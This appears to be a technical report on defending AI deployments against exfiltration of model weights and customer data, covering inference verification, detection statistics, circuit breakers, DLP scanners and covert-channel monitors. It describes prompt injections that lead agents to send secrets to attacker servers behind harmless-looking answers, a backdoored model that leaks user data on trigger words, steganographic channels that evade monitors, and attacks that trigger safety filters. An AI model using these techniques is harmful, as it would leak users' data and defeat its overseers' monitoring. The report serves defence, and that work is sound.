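Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) use a stricter test in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. They check whether the model would have written this exact text, given the same question and random numbers. Fluent text fails if the model would have chosen other words.

The method depends on how a model picks its words. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then uses a random number to choose one. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, and anyone who knows the seed can reproduce them. The check then works as follows:

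1. A server at the edge of the system logs each question, each answer, the seed and the exact version of the model.
2. A separate, isolated verification server draws a random sample of these records.
3. It runs a trusted copy of the model over the question and the finished answer. One pass gives the probabilities at every position, which is much cheaper than writing the answer again.
4. With the recorded seed, it works out which token the model should have chosen at each position and compares it with the token that was sent.

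Graphics processors add numbers in varying orders, and rounding makes the sums differ slightly. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model selects, so a token that doesn't match the verifier's hasn't necessarily been altered. The verifier therefore has to accept any token that rounding could plausibly have produced, and a thief can hide data by choosing among those tokens.

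If the verifier would accept k different tokens at some position, the choice among them can carry at most log₂ k bits of hidden data, which is zero if k is 1 and one bit if k is 2. In the paper's experiments, rounding left more than one acceptable token at only about 2% of positions. If there are two acceptable tokens at each of those positions, an answer can hide an average of 0.02 bits per token. A free choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens carries almost 17 bits, more than 800 times as much.

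The researchers tested four openly available models, two Llama and two Qwen, with 3 to 30 billion parameters. They took 500 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations and generated answers of up to 500 tokens. About 0.1% of the largest model's honestly generated tokens received the most suspicious score. For these tokens, the researchers also checked whether the token was among the model's top choices. A doubtful token that is one of the top eight can carry at most 3 bits. For the largest model, less than 0.5% of the text's capacity remained available for hidden data. This would slow theft by a factor of more than 200, so stealing a 1 TB model at 1 TB of traffic a day would take over 200 days instead of one.

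The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 10⁻² (1%), but its list of contributions gives 10⁻²% (0.01%). Because the scores apply to individual tokens, an honest answer of 500 tokens would contain five false alarms on average at 1%, whereas only about one such answer in 20 would contain any at 0.01%. At either rate, an operator would have to combine the scores by user, machine or period before acting on them, and the paper does not specify how.

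The slowdown also applies only to a thief who wants to stay hidden. One who doesn't mind detection can send data at the full permitted rate until somebody stops the traffic, so the operator still needs a volume limit and a quick response. Output compression and verification work against different thieves, so their gains do not multiply. Compressing the output tenfold makes a blatant theft take ten days instead of one, but it doesn't further slow a hidden thief, because an acceptable answer can hide the same number of bits however compactly the system sends it.

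The calculation does not account for compression of the weights. If Brown and Mazeika's 16-fold figure holds, the estimate falls from a little over 200 days to about 13. The 0.5% figure comes from ordinary prompts, and a thief could search for prompts that leave more tokens open. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how much this would help. They also did not test models as large as the leading commercial ones. Some methods of speeding up text generation would also widen the tolerance.

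The guarantee rests on several conditions about the surrounding system:

- The verification server runs the correct code and cannot itself leak the weights.
- Every answer that leaves appears in the log, next to the question that prompted it, and nobody can alter the log afterwards.
- The thief cannot predict which answers the server will check.
- The thief cannot influence the random numbers. Someone who could retry seeds until one produced a convenient answer could send messages that pass every check.
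- No other channel is available, such as the timing of the answers.

The requirement on timing is hard to meet completely, for the reasons Lampson gave about covert channels. The others are demanding because the scheme assumes that the thief already controls the machines that run the model, so the log and the verifier must be kept out of the thief's reach. The paper suggests running the verifier on separate hardware, or using an older copy of the code from before the break-in. Random checking is easier, because if 1% of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

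### Theft that no outbound limit covers

A volume limit can't stop someone from carrying a storage drive out of the data centre, because that data never passes through the limiter. Greenblatt's 25% estimate explicitly left out thieves who enter the building. The limit also doesn't cover copies of the weights in backups or at a cloud partner, unless those places have their own limits.

A thief may also not need to move the weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological content. Nobody took any weights. The contractors could send questions and read the answers, and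 a bandwidth limit has to let that traffic through.

A customer can even build a copy of a model without stealing the original. In distillation, a developer collects large numbers of a model's answers and trains a new model to imitate them. Output verification does not detect this, because the answers are genuine and so match the recomputed text. Defenders instead have to look for customers whose questions suggest they are collecting training data. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns that models built this way without permission are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

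## The arithmetic of false alarms, delay and automatic stopping

A volume limit gives defenders time, but this only helps if they notice the theft and stop it. Theft is hard to notice because it is rare among harmless sessions.

### Base rates

Suppose the support company has grown and its agents now handle 1,000,000 sessions a day, 10 of which leak data. A detector flags 99% of the leaking sessions and 0.1% of the harmless ones. On an average day it raises 9.9 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so only about 1% of alarms are true. If checking an alarm takes ten minutes, the false ones take 167 hours a day, which would occupy 21 people on eight-hour shifts.

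People tend to guess a much higher chance, because they think about the detector's accuracy and forget how rare leaks are. Statisticians call this the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied it to computer security using Bayes' theorem:

P(leak | alarm) = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of sessions that leak, d is the share of leaks that the detector catches, and f is the false-positive rate. For the support company, p is 0.00001, so f largely determines the result:

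| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9.9 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 9.9 | 91% |

Catching more leaks barely changes these shares. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a detector that caught every leak would raise the share of true alarms from 0.98% to 0.99%.

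Axelsson's own example was a small network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. In the published tests he compared with this requirement, several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. These included all the detectors that looked for departures from normal behaviour. Some that looked for known attacks came close to the requirement.

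He found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff tolerate. Studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time, so even the 0.001% row may be too lenient. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, concluded that the problem persists and that the field still has no clear idea of what counts as a low false-alarm rate.

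Small tests can't show that a false-alarm rate is this low. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compared two ways of noticing that an agent's work has gone wrong. A statistical monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 17% of healthy runs. Fixed checks, such as recomputing a total from the data that the agent's tools had returned, caught 60% of failures and flagged none of 63 healthy runs. These were ordinary failures, which are far more common than theft. Even zero false alarms in 63 runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 4.6%, or 46,000 false alarms a day at the support company. To show that the rate is below 0.001%, the company would need about 300,000 harmless sessions in a row without an alarm. It handles that many before midday, but somebody would have to confirm that they were harmless.

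A false-alarm rate also looks lower when measured per request than per session. A detector that flags 0.1% of harmless requests flags nearly 5% of harmless sessions of 50 requests.

### How allowlists and labels make alarms more accurate

Labels help by reducing the number of sessions the detector has to examine. Suppose the labels show that only 50,000 of the million sessions touched customer records, and suppose all ten leaks were among them. If the detector examines only those sessions, with the same 0.1% false-positive rate, it raises 50 false alarms a day, and the share of alarms that are real rises from 1% to 17%.

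A short allowlist lowers the false-positive rate because harmless sessions rarely try to reach an unlisted host. If the rate falls to 0.01%, the company gets five false alarms a day and 66% of its alarms are true. The operator first has to stop software in the sandbox from making routine requests to unlisted hosts. For example, a library that checks for updates whenever it starts will cause the same refused request in every session until someone turns the check off.

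This works only if the labels are reliable. If they miss two of the ten leaking sessions, the detector never examines those two, and the share of leaks it catches falls from 99% to 79%.

The company could also require two different signals before raising an alarm, such as an unusual volume and a match in the DLP filter. If the DLP filter matches 1% of harmless sessions, independently of the volume signal, both signals occur in 0.001% of harmless sessions. But if the filter catches 90% of leaks, requiring both signals lowers detection to 89%.

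### Waiting for more evidence

A detector can also avoid false alarms by waiting for more evidence, but data keeps leaving in the meantime. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, calls a detector tuned for speed "trigger-happy" and says that one tuned too heavily against false alarms reacts late.

The standard method for this problem is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which Page proposed in 1954. Suppose the support agent sends the courier's site 2 kB per ticket on average, with a standard deviation of 1 kB and a bell-shaped distribution. A hijacked agent adds one customer record to each request, which raises the average to 3 kB. A single 3 kB request is weak evidence of a hijack, since about one in six harmless requests is at least that large.

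CUSUM gives each request a score, the logarithm of how much more likely its size is under theft than under normal operation. With these numbers, the score is simply the size in kilobytes minus 2.5. The test adds up the scores but never lets the total fall below zero:

W(new) = max(0, W(old) + size − 2.5)

The test raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold. In normal operation the scores average −0.5, so W stays near zero. During a theft they average +0.5, so W climbs. A threshold of 6.9 keeps false alarms to at most one per 1,000 requests on average, and the test detects a theft after about 14 requests. A threshold of 13.8 keeps false alarms to at most one per 1,000,000 requests on average, but detection takes about 28 requests.

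The delay only doubles because it grows with the logarithm of the false-alarm rate. As Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain, the average delay is approximately

|ln α| / D

where α is the permitted number of false alarms per observation and D is the average score per observation after the change. As α becomes small, no other test can do substantially better. The survey also shows the trade-off on a much fainter signal, a shift of one-tenth of a standard deviation starting at observation 500. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM noticed the shift 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have been quicker, but it would have produced a false alarm at observation 112.

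In this model, stealing at a tenth of the speed lets the thief take ten times as much before the alarm. If the hijacked agent spreads each record over ten requests, it adds only 0.1 kB to each request, and D falls from 0.5 to 0.005. Even a test tuned to this smaller change needs about 1,400 requests at the lower threshold. By then about 140 records have left, compared with 14 in the faster theft. The access key fits in one request and barely changes the total.

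These figures assume that the company knows exactly what normal traffic and theft look like, but a real detector has to learn normal behaviour from past activity, and what it learns may not apply in new conditions. When Dubey calibrated a CUSUM monitor on one language model and used it on another, the monitor flagged 75% of healthy runs. Monitors of this kind also need time to collect evidence. In a collection of 771 failed agent runs from another project, 61% ended within three steps of going wrong, and neither of the two monitors Dubey compared detected any of those failures.

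Real detectors can also be much slower than the theoretical limit. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses CUSUM to find the point where a model's text becomes false. In theory, the shortest possible average delay was about 1.3 tokens at a 1% false-alarm rate. The trained detector took 11 to 13 tokens at a matched rate, counting only the cases it caught.

### How much leaves before the session stops

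Once a theft is under way, the amount lost is

loss = rate × (detection delay + stopping delay)

up to the size of the asset. The security writer Winn Schwartau made a similar calculation the basis of what he calls time-based security. A system is secure if its protection holds for longer than detection and reaction take together. If the protection may fail at once, the defender should ask how much a thief can take in the time that remains. In his example of a network, detection takes 10 seconds, notifying someone takes two minutes, getting that person to a place where they can act takes five, and the repair takes two. The thief has 9 minutes and 10 seconds.

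At 10 Mbit/s, that is enough for 688 MB. Other response times give:

| Detection plus stopping | Data out at 10 Mbit/s | Share of the 100 MB customer table | Share of the 1 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.25 MB | 1.25% | 0.0001% |
| 40 seconds | 50 MB | 50% | 0.005% |
| 6 minutes | 450 MB | All of it, after 80 seconds | 0.045% |
| 30 minutes | 2.25 GB | All of it | 0.23% |
| 1 hour | 4.5 GB | All of it | 0.45% |

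A one-hour response is easily fast enough for the weights but far too slow for the customer table. Any capacity saved up for busy periods adds to the amount of data that can leave in that hour.

The company can also use the formula to choose a limit. If it can accept the loss of 100 customer records, or 100 kB, it has to stop a 10 Mbit/s transfer within 0.08 seconds. No person can react that fast, so the check would have to hold data back before it leaves. With a six-minute response, the company would have to limit the session to about 2.2 kbit/s. That is slow for a web tool but enough for two short messages a minute.

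### The circuit breaker

An automatic breaker shortens the stopping delay because nobody has to read an alarm or reach a keyboard. Software engineers developed the pattern for a different problem. *Circuit Breaker* (2014), an article by the programmer Martin Fowler, credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with making it popular. When a remote service stops responding, every program that calls it has to wait. The waiting calls use up memory and other resources until the callers fail too, and the failure spreads. A breaker between caller and service prevents this by moving between three states:

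| State | In ordinary software | Adapted to data theft |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Calls go through while the breaker counts failures | Requests go through while the breaker counts refusals and alarms |
| Open | Once failures reach a threshold, every call returns an error immediately | The breaker blocks outbound requests |
| Half-open | After a waiting period, one trial call goes through; success closes the breaker and failure opens it again | A person reviews the session and decides whether to close the breaker |

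The ordinary design needs changes because a thief can exploit its rules. In Fowler's simplest version, five failures open the breaker, but any successful call resets the count to zero. A hijacked agent could make four forbidden requests, then a permitted one, and repeat this without ever opening the breaker. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* counts recent failures within a set period, which suits security better if permitted requests don't reset the count.

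The trial call is also a problem. In ordinary software, a successful trial call is evidence that the remote service has recovered. Here it would only show that the destination had received the data, so the breaker would close as soon as one stolen record arrived. Podala Narasimha's version therefore hands the case to a human.

### What the breaker has to cut

Cutting a connection ends the current transfer and disturbs little else, but the agent can open another connection. Revoking a credential also stops a thief who has copied it, but it stops any harmless programs that share it too. Killing the agent's process may not stop the programs it started. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026), which describes a supervisor for agents on scientific computing clusters, reports a case where the stop signal reached the agent but not the simulation job it had launched. The developers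 therefore changed the supervisor to signal the whole tree of processes. To end a session fully, a breaker has to stop the agent and every program it started, close their connections and revoke the session's credentials.

Some agent software does not stop automatically when an alarm is raised. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) examined version 0.2.16 of LangChain, a widely used library for building agents. A developer can add a review after each step, but by default the review's warning only becomes input for the next step. The warning stops the agent only if the developer writes code to do that.

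Even explicit stop commands can fail. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six frameworks, the libraries that run an agent's loop and its tools, and found a case in each where the framework reported that it had cancelled a run but the run's action still took effect afterwards. A common cause was a tool running on a separate thread, which the cancellation did not reach. Usually only one action completes after a cancellation, but it could be the upload of the whole customer table.

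Five of the frameworks can also pause for human approval before a sensitive action. In all five, another action from the same step went ahead during the pause. If the support agent proposes a refund and an e-mail together, and only the refund needs approval, the e-mail goes out while the person is still deciding. When live models were given tasks written to test for this flaw, it let an action through during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so the flaw seldom mattered.

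Khan's remedy routes every action through a gate outside the framework. The gate holds actions while a decision is pending and rejects them after a cancellation. It blocked every violation he had measured and added about a millisecond to each write. Like an egress proxy, it works only if no action can bypass it.

### Half-finished work and broken monitors

A sudden stop can leave work half done. The support agent may have cancelled a customer's order but not yet placed the replacement. Restarting the agent can also repeat work, because both versions of LangGraph that Khan tested rerun an interrupted step from the start. If the agent had already paid a refund in that step, it could pay it twice. Three other frameworks avoid this by keeping a record of completed work. The company needs such a record anyway, so that staff can finish or undo what the agent began.

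The monitor or the breaker can also break down. A system that fails open then lets traffic through unchecked, which gives a thief a reason to crash the monitor first. One that fails closed stops the traffic, so every fault causes an outage, though the support company can soften this by sending customers to human staff. (The terms are confusing because a closed circuit breaker lets traffic through.)

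One way to fail closed is to give agents leases, which are permissions that expire unless the supervisor renews them, so no stop signal has to reach the agent. In a test of the runtime for scientific clusters, 16 agents paused after 7.8 to 7.9 seconds, when their 10-second leases ran out. The lease length adds to the stopping delay, and ten seconds at 10 Mbit/s is enough to transfer 12,500 customer records.

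### When to stop automatically

Axelsson's limit concerns human attention, which an automatic breaker doesn't need. Suppose cutting a session prevents the whole loss, and 1% of alarms are true. Cutting the session on every alarm is then worthwhile if a leak does more than about 100 times as much damage as wrongly ending a harmless session. This is easily true for the support agent, since a false alarm interrupts one conversation and a leak may expose 100,000 customers. On the cluster that holds the weights, a false alarm might halt days of computation, so the company needs more accurate alarms there before it stops work automatically.

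*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* sets out the same dilemma: acting on every alarm is costly, but ignoring them makes the detector useless. A graded response can make false alarms less disruptive. After a weak alarm, the company might slow the session from 10 Mbit/s to 10 kbit/s while a person investigates. At most 4.5 MB, or 4,500 records, could then leave during an hour's investigation, and a harmless session could continue at the lower speed. The company could block all further web access after a request to an unlisted host, and end the session after an exact match with a customer record.

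Automatic stopping also gives attackers a way to cause an outage. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, triggered false positives in filters that screen requests to language models. By adding about 30 harmless-looking characters to users' prompts, they made Meta's Llama Guard 3 filter block over 97% of requests. This result required the attacker to know the filter's internal parameters and be able to alter users' prompt templates.

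Someone attacking the support company would need much less, because anyone can write a ticket asking the agent to open collector.example. If five refusals shut down the whole service, an attacker could trigger the shutdown with five such tickets. The breaker should therefore cut off only the session that handled the ticket. A breaker for the whole service is still useful against a widespread attack, but it should require evidence that strangers can't produce so easily.

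### Combining layers

Suppose that egress controls miss 10% of theft attempts, classification misses 20% and monitoring misses 30%. If their failures are independent, all three miss

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006

or 0.6% of attempts. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives a more extreme example, in which enough layers with a 10% failure rate reduce the total risk to one in ten billion, again assuming independence.

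Now suppose that 5% of attempts use a route that no layer covers, such as DNS lookups that bypass the proxy. The total becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.006 = 0.0557

or about 5.6%, more than nine times as high. Halving the miss rate of every layer would only lower it to 5.1%. Reducing the share of attempts on the uncovered route from 5% to 1% would lower it to 1.6%, so the company should look for such routes before it improves its detectors. Nor will the share stay at 5% if thieves learn about the route, since they can then use it every time.

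Layers can also share weaknesses without an obvious hole. If the other two layers miss exactly the attempts that get past the egress controls, they add nothing, and 10% of attempts still get past all three layers. *Defense in Depth* (2019) shows that a defender then needs more or better defences to reach the same level of risk. Security products often share weaknesses like this. *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (2020) cites a comparison of malware scanners in which 16 were closely related, and six of those gave nearly identical answers on 98% of the files.

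The risk is greater if a company uses one language model as the agent, the content filter and the reviewer of alarms. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that these components share blind spots, and cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. Different kinds of detector can complement each other better. In one of Dubey's comparisons, a language model acting as judge caught every case in which an agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of cases in which the agent received corrupted information. The statistical monitor caught all the cases of corrupted information.

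A thief may also try more than once. Even with a miss rate of 0.6%, there is a 45% chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts gets through. A breaker helps if it shuts out the thief after the first alarm, but a stranger can open another ticket under a new name. Adding layers that can each stop a session also increases false alarms. Three layers that each flag a different 0.1% of harmless sessions would interrupt 3,000 of the company's million daily sessions.

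## Experiments on inspecting outbound content

The calculations above assumed that the DLP filter catches 90% of leaks and flags 1% of harmless sessions. Real filters do better on some data and far worse on other data, depending on how they recognise it and which part of the agent's traffic they inspect.

### How DLP recognises sensitive data

The simplest method looks for patterns. A rule for payment cards finds a run of digits of the right length and applies the Luhn check, a checksum test that every valid card number passes. One in ten random numbers also passes, so long order numbers cause some false matches. Pattern rules can be written without knowledge of the company's data, but they only work for data with a fixed format.

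Exact matching needs a list of the values to protect. The company usually stores them as hashes, short codes computed from each value, and the software compares them with hashes of outgoing values. If the support company loaded its 100,000 customer records this way, the filter would flag a customer's phone number and ignore other phone numbers. Somebody has to keep the list up to date, and the software has to convert every value to one format before hashing it, because the same number with and without a country code has two different hashes.

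Document fingerprinting detects passages copied from longer texts. The software hashes every run of, say, eight consecutive words in a confidential document and looks for the same hashes in outgoing text. It can find one copied paragraph in a long message, but it needs a copy of each document beforehand and misses paraphrases that change at least one word in every run of eight.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples, which need to resemble the company's own text. It can use the surrounding words, for instance to distinguish a date of birth from a delivery date. It outputs a probability, so someone has to choose the threshold for blocking.

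All four methods need readable text, so the scanner must run in a decrypting proxy or before encryption, for example in the gateway that handles tool calls. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a payments company that scans prompts in its own gateway before they go to outside language models. The gateway scans with both patterns and a trained model. It can block a request, mask the sensitive parts, or replace them with realistic substitutes and restore the originals in the answer. If a check cannot finish, the gateway does not send the request. The company treats this as a way to reduce exposure, not as a guarantee that every sensitive value stays inside.

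### Measured accuracy

Researchers report recall and precision for such scanners. Recall is the share of sensitive items the scanner finds, and precision is the share of its matches that are sensitive.

Gorijala (2026), in *Secrets That Survive Everything*, compared nine scanners on 194 real credentials. They came from the code that 113 web applications, all belonging to one organisation, sent to visitors' browsers. Four of the results show the range:

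| Scanner | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| SecretSifter | 86.3% | 77.8% |
| TruffleHog | 89.9% | 36.6% |
| SecretFinder | 4.3% | 32.5% |
| Nuclei | 100% | 3.6% |

Gorijala developed SecretSifter, so its lead needs independent confirmation. SecretFinder matched 1,402 harmless strings, many of them identifiers with the same shape as a key. TruffleHog's recall depended heavily on its rules. Adding six patterns raised it from 7.0% to 49.6% on a subset of 129 credentials. The nine scanners together missed 27 of the 194 credentials. Scanners that only read the code also missed credentials that developers had encrypted, even though the decryption key was in the same code.

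Trained models do much better on data that resembles their training examples. de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested a small model that marks names, addresses, account numbers, passwords and similar data in text. These figures count individual tokens:

| Dataset | Content | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k | Synthetic text with personal data | 94.0% | 98.0% |
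| CredData | Credentials in program code | 74.7% | 96.5% |
| SPY | Synthetic legal and medical questions | 41.4% | 79.5% |
| SPY, after further training on 10% of its training examples | The same | 96.3% | 96.0% |

Precision on SPY is low partly because SPY defines personal data differently, counting only the questioner's own details. Recall on CredData may be overstated. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) reports that the people who built CredData ran existing scanners and reviewed the results by hand. A credential that no scanner flagged could therefore be missing from the answer key, and Gorijala's 27 show that such credentials exist.

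Privacy Filter also relies on context. On simple synthetic examples, it found 86.3% of sensitive values when a phrase such as "my phone number is" came first, but 58.4% when the value stood alone. For passwords and keys, the share fell from 70.8% to 36.1%. A key in an outgoing web address often has no such phrase next to it. The filter also missed many values in unusual formats, finding 63.1% of those with odd spacing and 67.4% of numbers written out as words.

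Data without a recognisable form is even harder to detect. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) tested a detector for messages between agents. Before tuning, the detector found 85.0% of values sensitive in themselves, 65.1% of those sensitive because of their format, and 36.0% of those sensitive because of their context, such as a patient's main complaint or an internal note.

High scores on a balanced test can also mislead. In *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025), a fine-tuned model had an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.985 on 3,000 strings that pattern rules had picked out. Half of the strings were real secrets. If only one string in 1,000 were a secret, and the model correctly classified 98.5% of secrets and 98.5% of other strings, about 6% of the strings it flagged would be secrets.

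### Leaks that the visible answer does not show

A scanner also has to read the message that carries the data. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's visible answers with its network traffic. In each run, a user asked the agent to summarise a web page that contained a hidden instruction to send a secret to a server the researchers controlled. The software around the agent automatically fetched the page's title, description and text and added them to the agent's input. The server's log showed whether the agent had complied.

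The agent ran on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model. The researchers put the instruction in four different parts of the page, delivered the page in two ways, and asked for the secret either whole or in pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

The agent contacted the server in 423 runs, or 88.1%. It never did so in the 120 control runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's answer to the user looked harmless, so a filter on the answer would have missed these attacks.

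An agent can contact the server without leaking the secret. When the instruction asked for the whole secret, the agent contacted the server in 99% of runs, and its first request contained sensitive data in 96.7%. When the instruction asked for pieces, the agent contacted the server in 77% of runs, and its first request contained recognisable sensitive data in only 26.3%. Splitting the secret therefore made the attack less reliable but each request harder to recognise. The exact figures for split secrets are doubtful, because the paper reports a lower leak rate for the first three requests (15.8%) than for the first request alone, which is impossible under its own definition.

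Lan and colleagues then tested defences on one of the combinations, with 30 runs each:

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to contact the server | Runs in which it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Security rules in the agent's instructions | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Markers around untrusted text | 100% | 100% |
| Rules and markers | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Allowlist of domains | 100% | 0% |
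| Block on suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Keyword filter on the request | 23.3% | 0% |
| Randomness filter on the request | 0% | 0% |

The allowlist result is the clearest. The agent tried every time and the allowlist blocked every attempt, although the researchers had deliberately chosen a destination plainly outside the list. The two content filters are harder to judge because attempts fell sharply, even though a filter that checks finished requests shouldn't affect whether the agent makes them. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes reformatted the secret or avoided random-looking strings, but they did not test this explanation. Because the keyword filter had only seven attempts to block and the randomness filter had none, the zeros in the last column are little evidence of how accurate these filters are.

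The randomness filter also misses hexadecimal keys. It flags values with more than 4 bits of entropy per character, a measure of how varied the characters are. Hexadecimal uses only 16 symbols, so a hexadecimal string cannot exceed 4 bits per character, and the support company's 64-character key would pass undetected. A lower threshold for hexadecimal strings would catch the key, but it would also flag many harmless file checksums.

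The experiment deliberately favoured the attacker. The secret was in plain view of the model, and the agent's standard instructions contained no security advice. Lan and colleagues did not test any larger models, so the 88.1% is not an estimate for commercial agents.

### Filters on incoming text

Many guardrail products check what an agent reads. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) tested some of them against a model that its supplier had tampered with. They gave three open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that starts only when certain words appear. The trigger words were ordinary terms from a subject such as livestreaming or dementia care. When they appeared, the model looked up its stored data about the user and sent it, encoded, in a request that resembled a web search.

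The backdoor worked in 94% to 99% of queries containing the trigger words. The models' scores on a standard conversation test fell by less than 1%, so a user would have little reason to suspect anything.

The attacker's server replied to each request with text that looked like a search result. Zhang and Pei checked whether this text reached the model through seven rerankers, which are models that sort search results by relevance and here kept the best five. They then added one of two guardrail products, NeMo Guardrails or LLM Guard. The figures show how often the reply got through:

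| The server's reply | Rerankers only | With NeMo Guardrails | With LLM Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant information only | 99.9% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| An open request for personal details added | 66.1% | 40.3% | 27.1% |
| The request disguised as information | 88.6% | 86.7% | 81.2% |

LLM Guard and the rerankers together stopped almost three-quarters of the open requests for personal details. They correctly let through the purely relevant replies, which contained nothing harmful. But the user's data had already left in the outgoing request, which none of these filters read, so making them more accurate would not have prevented that first leak.

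The disguised replies are meant to draw more information out of the user in later turns. Using a model that assumes a fully cooperative user, Zhang and Pei estimate that an attacker could collect about 7.8 of 10 personal details in five turns. The estimate falls to 2.6 if the conversation has only a 50% chance of continuing usefully at each turn. They recommend limiting outgoing requests to approved destinations, checking those requests for long unreadable strings, and separating tools that read private memory from tools that contact the network, but they did not test these measures.

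### Hidden information in ordinary messages

Even a scanner in the right place can miss a covert channel, which hides data in small details of an ordinary-looking message. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes software for this case.

The monitor rewrites everything that leaves. It mostly does not try to detect hidden messages, because some ways of hiding data are undetectable even in theory. In text, it removes invisible characters and standardizes spacing, punctuation and the choice between synonyms. In images and sound, it removes fine detail that people don't notice, unless a trusted program has signed the file. It can also delay messages so that their timing carries no information, and it limits how much suspicious content may go to each recipient.

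Metere wrote 15 programs that hide random bits in text, images, sound or timing, with matching programs to read the bits back. The test measured how much information a reader could still recover after the monitor processed the message. With every stage active, the reader recovered nothing from the text channels or from message timing. The monitor could not close one image channel but limited it to 3 bits per image, so sending the support company's 256-bit key would take 86 images.

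In the default setting, the average reduction for text was 60.2%. Stages that might damage legitimate messages only record their findings there. Four of the text channels still carried all their hidden data, although the monitor flagged every trial. Full enforcement can alter code or tables and delay messages. Metere presents the default as free of false positives but reports no trial on real traffic, so it is unknown how much full enforcement would disrupt legitimate messages.

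The results cover only 15 attack methods, and the same vendor employee wrote both the attacks and the monitor. The measurements left out the most thorough stage, in which a language model rephrases every message. If that model is unavailable, messages go out without rephrasing. An agent can always signal one bit by either sending a message or staying silent.

Rewriting also keeps the meaning of a message, because otherwise the agent would be useless. If the agent plainly states a customer's circumstances, they therefore remain in the rewritten message.

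### Data that a model has reworded

Suppose a customer's record says "account closed after bankruptcy in March", and a hijacked support agent writes to a stranger that the customer ran out of money this spring. The sentence contains no card number, no value from a protected list and no run of eight words from any company document. DLP recognises forms of data, and a language model can summarise, translate or re-encode data without help. In one of the laboratory incidents of 2026, a model got an access token past a scanner. (Labels that persist through such changes are a different approach, because they track where data came from.)

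*Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off, in which rewording easily defeats rules but models that judge meaning raise more false alarms. It also cites the security company Cyberhaven, which classified 34.8% of the data that employees submit to AI tools as sensitive. At that rate, a filter that blocked all sensitive data would stop much ordinary work.

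### A second model as judge

A common proposal is to have a second language model read each message and judge what it means. *AgentLeak* (2026), a test suite for leaks between agents, evaluated such a judge on English text only. The judge missed 7.4% of leaks, with fewer than 5% false positives.

Park, Kim and Shim (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, gave a judge a written policy of about 1,200 tokens and had it check prompts before they reached a coding agent. On 927 test prompts, it stopped 96.5% of those it should have stopped and wrongly blocked 3.0% of the harmless ones. The result depended on both the policy and the model:

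| Judge | Sensitive prompts stopped | Harmless prompts blocked | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b with the policy | 96.5% | 3.0% | 0.67 s |
| The same model with a one-line instruction | 60.1% | 1.6% | 0.76 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with the policy | 86.4% | 1.8% | 0.86 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B with the policy | 64.1% | 14.7% | 0.37 s |

These results probably overstate how well the method works. Park and colleagues generated the prompts from templates to represent people who paste in something they shouldn't or try to manipulate the judge, rather than an agent that rewords stolen data. They also designed the system to block a prompt whenever the judge's reply is not in the required format. This happened with about 10% of replies, but in the test they extracted the decision another way. The system as designed could therefore block more harmless prompts than the 3.0% suggests.

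At the support company, a judge that wrongly flagged 3.0% of a million daily sessions would raise 30,000 false alarms a day. With ten leaks a day, about one alarm in 3,100 would be real. Checking each of 50 requests in a session would add 33 seconds at the median delay. The judge also reads the sensitive data, so it should run inside the company's systems, as it does at the payments company.

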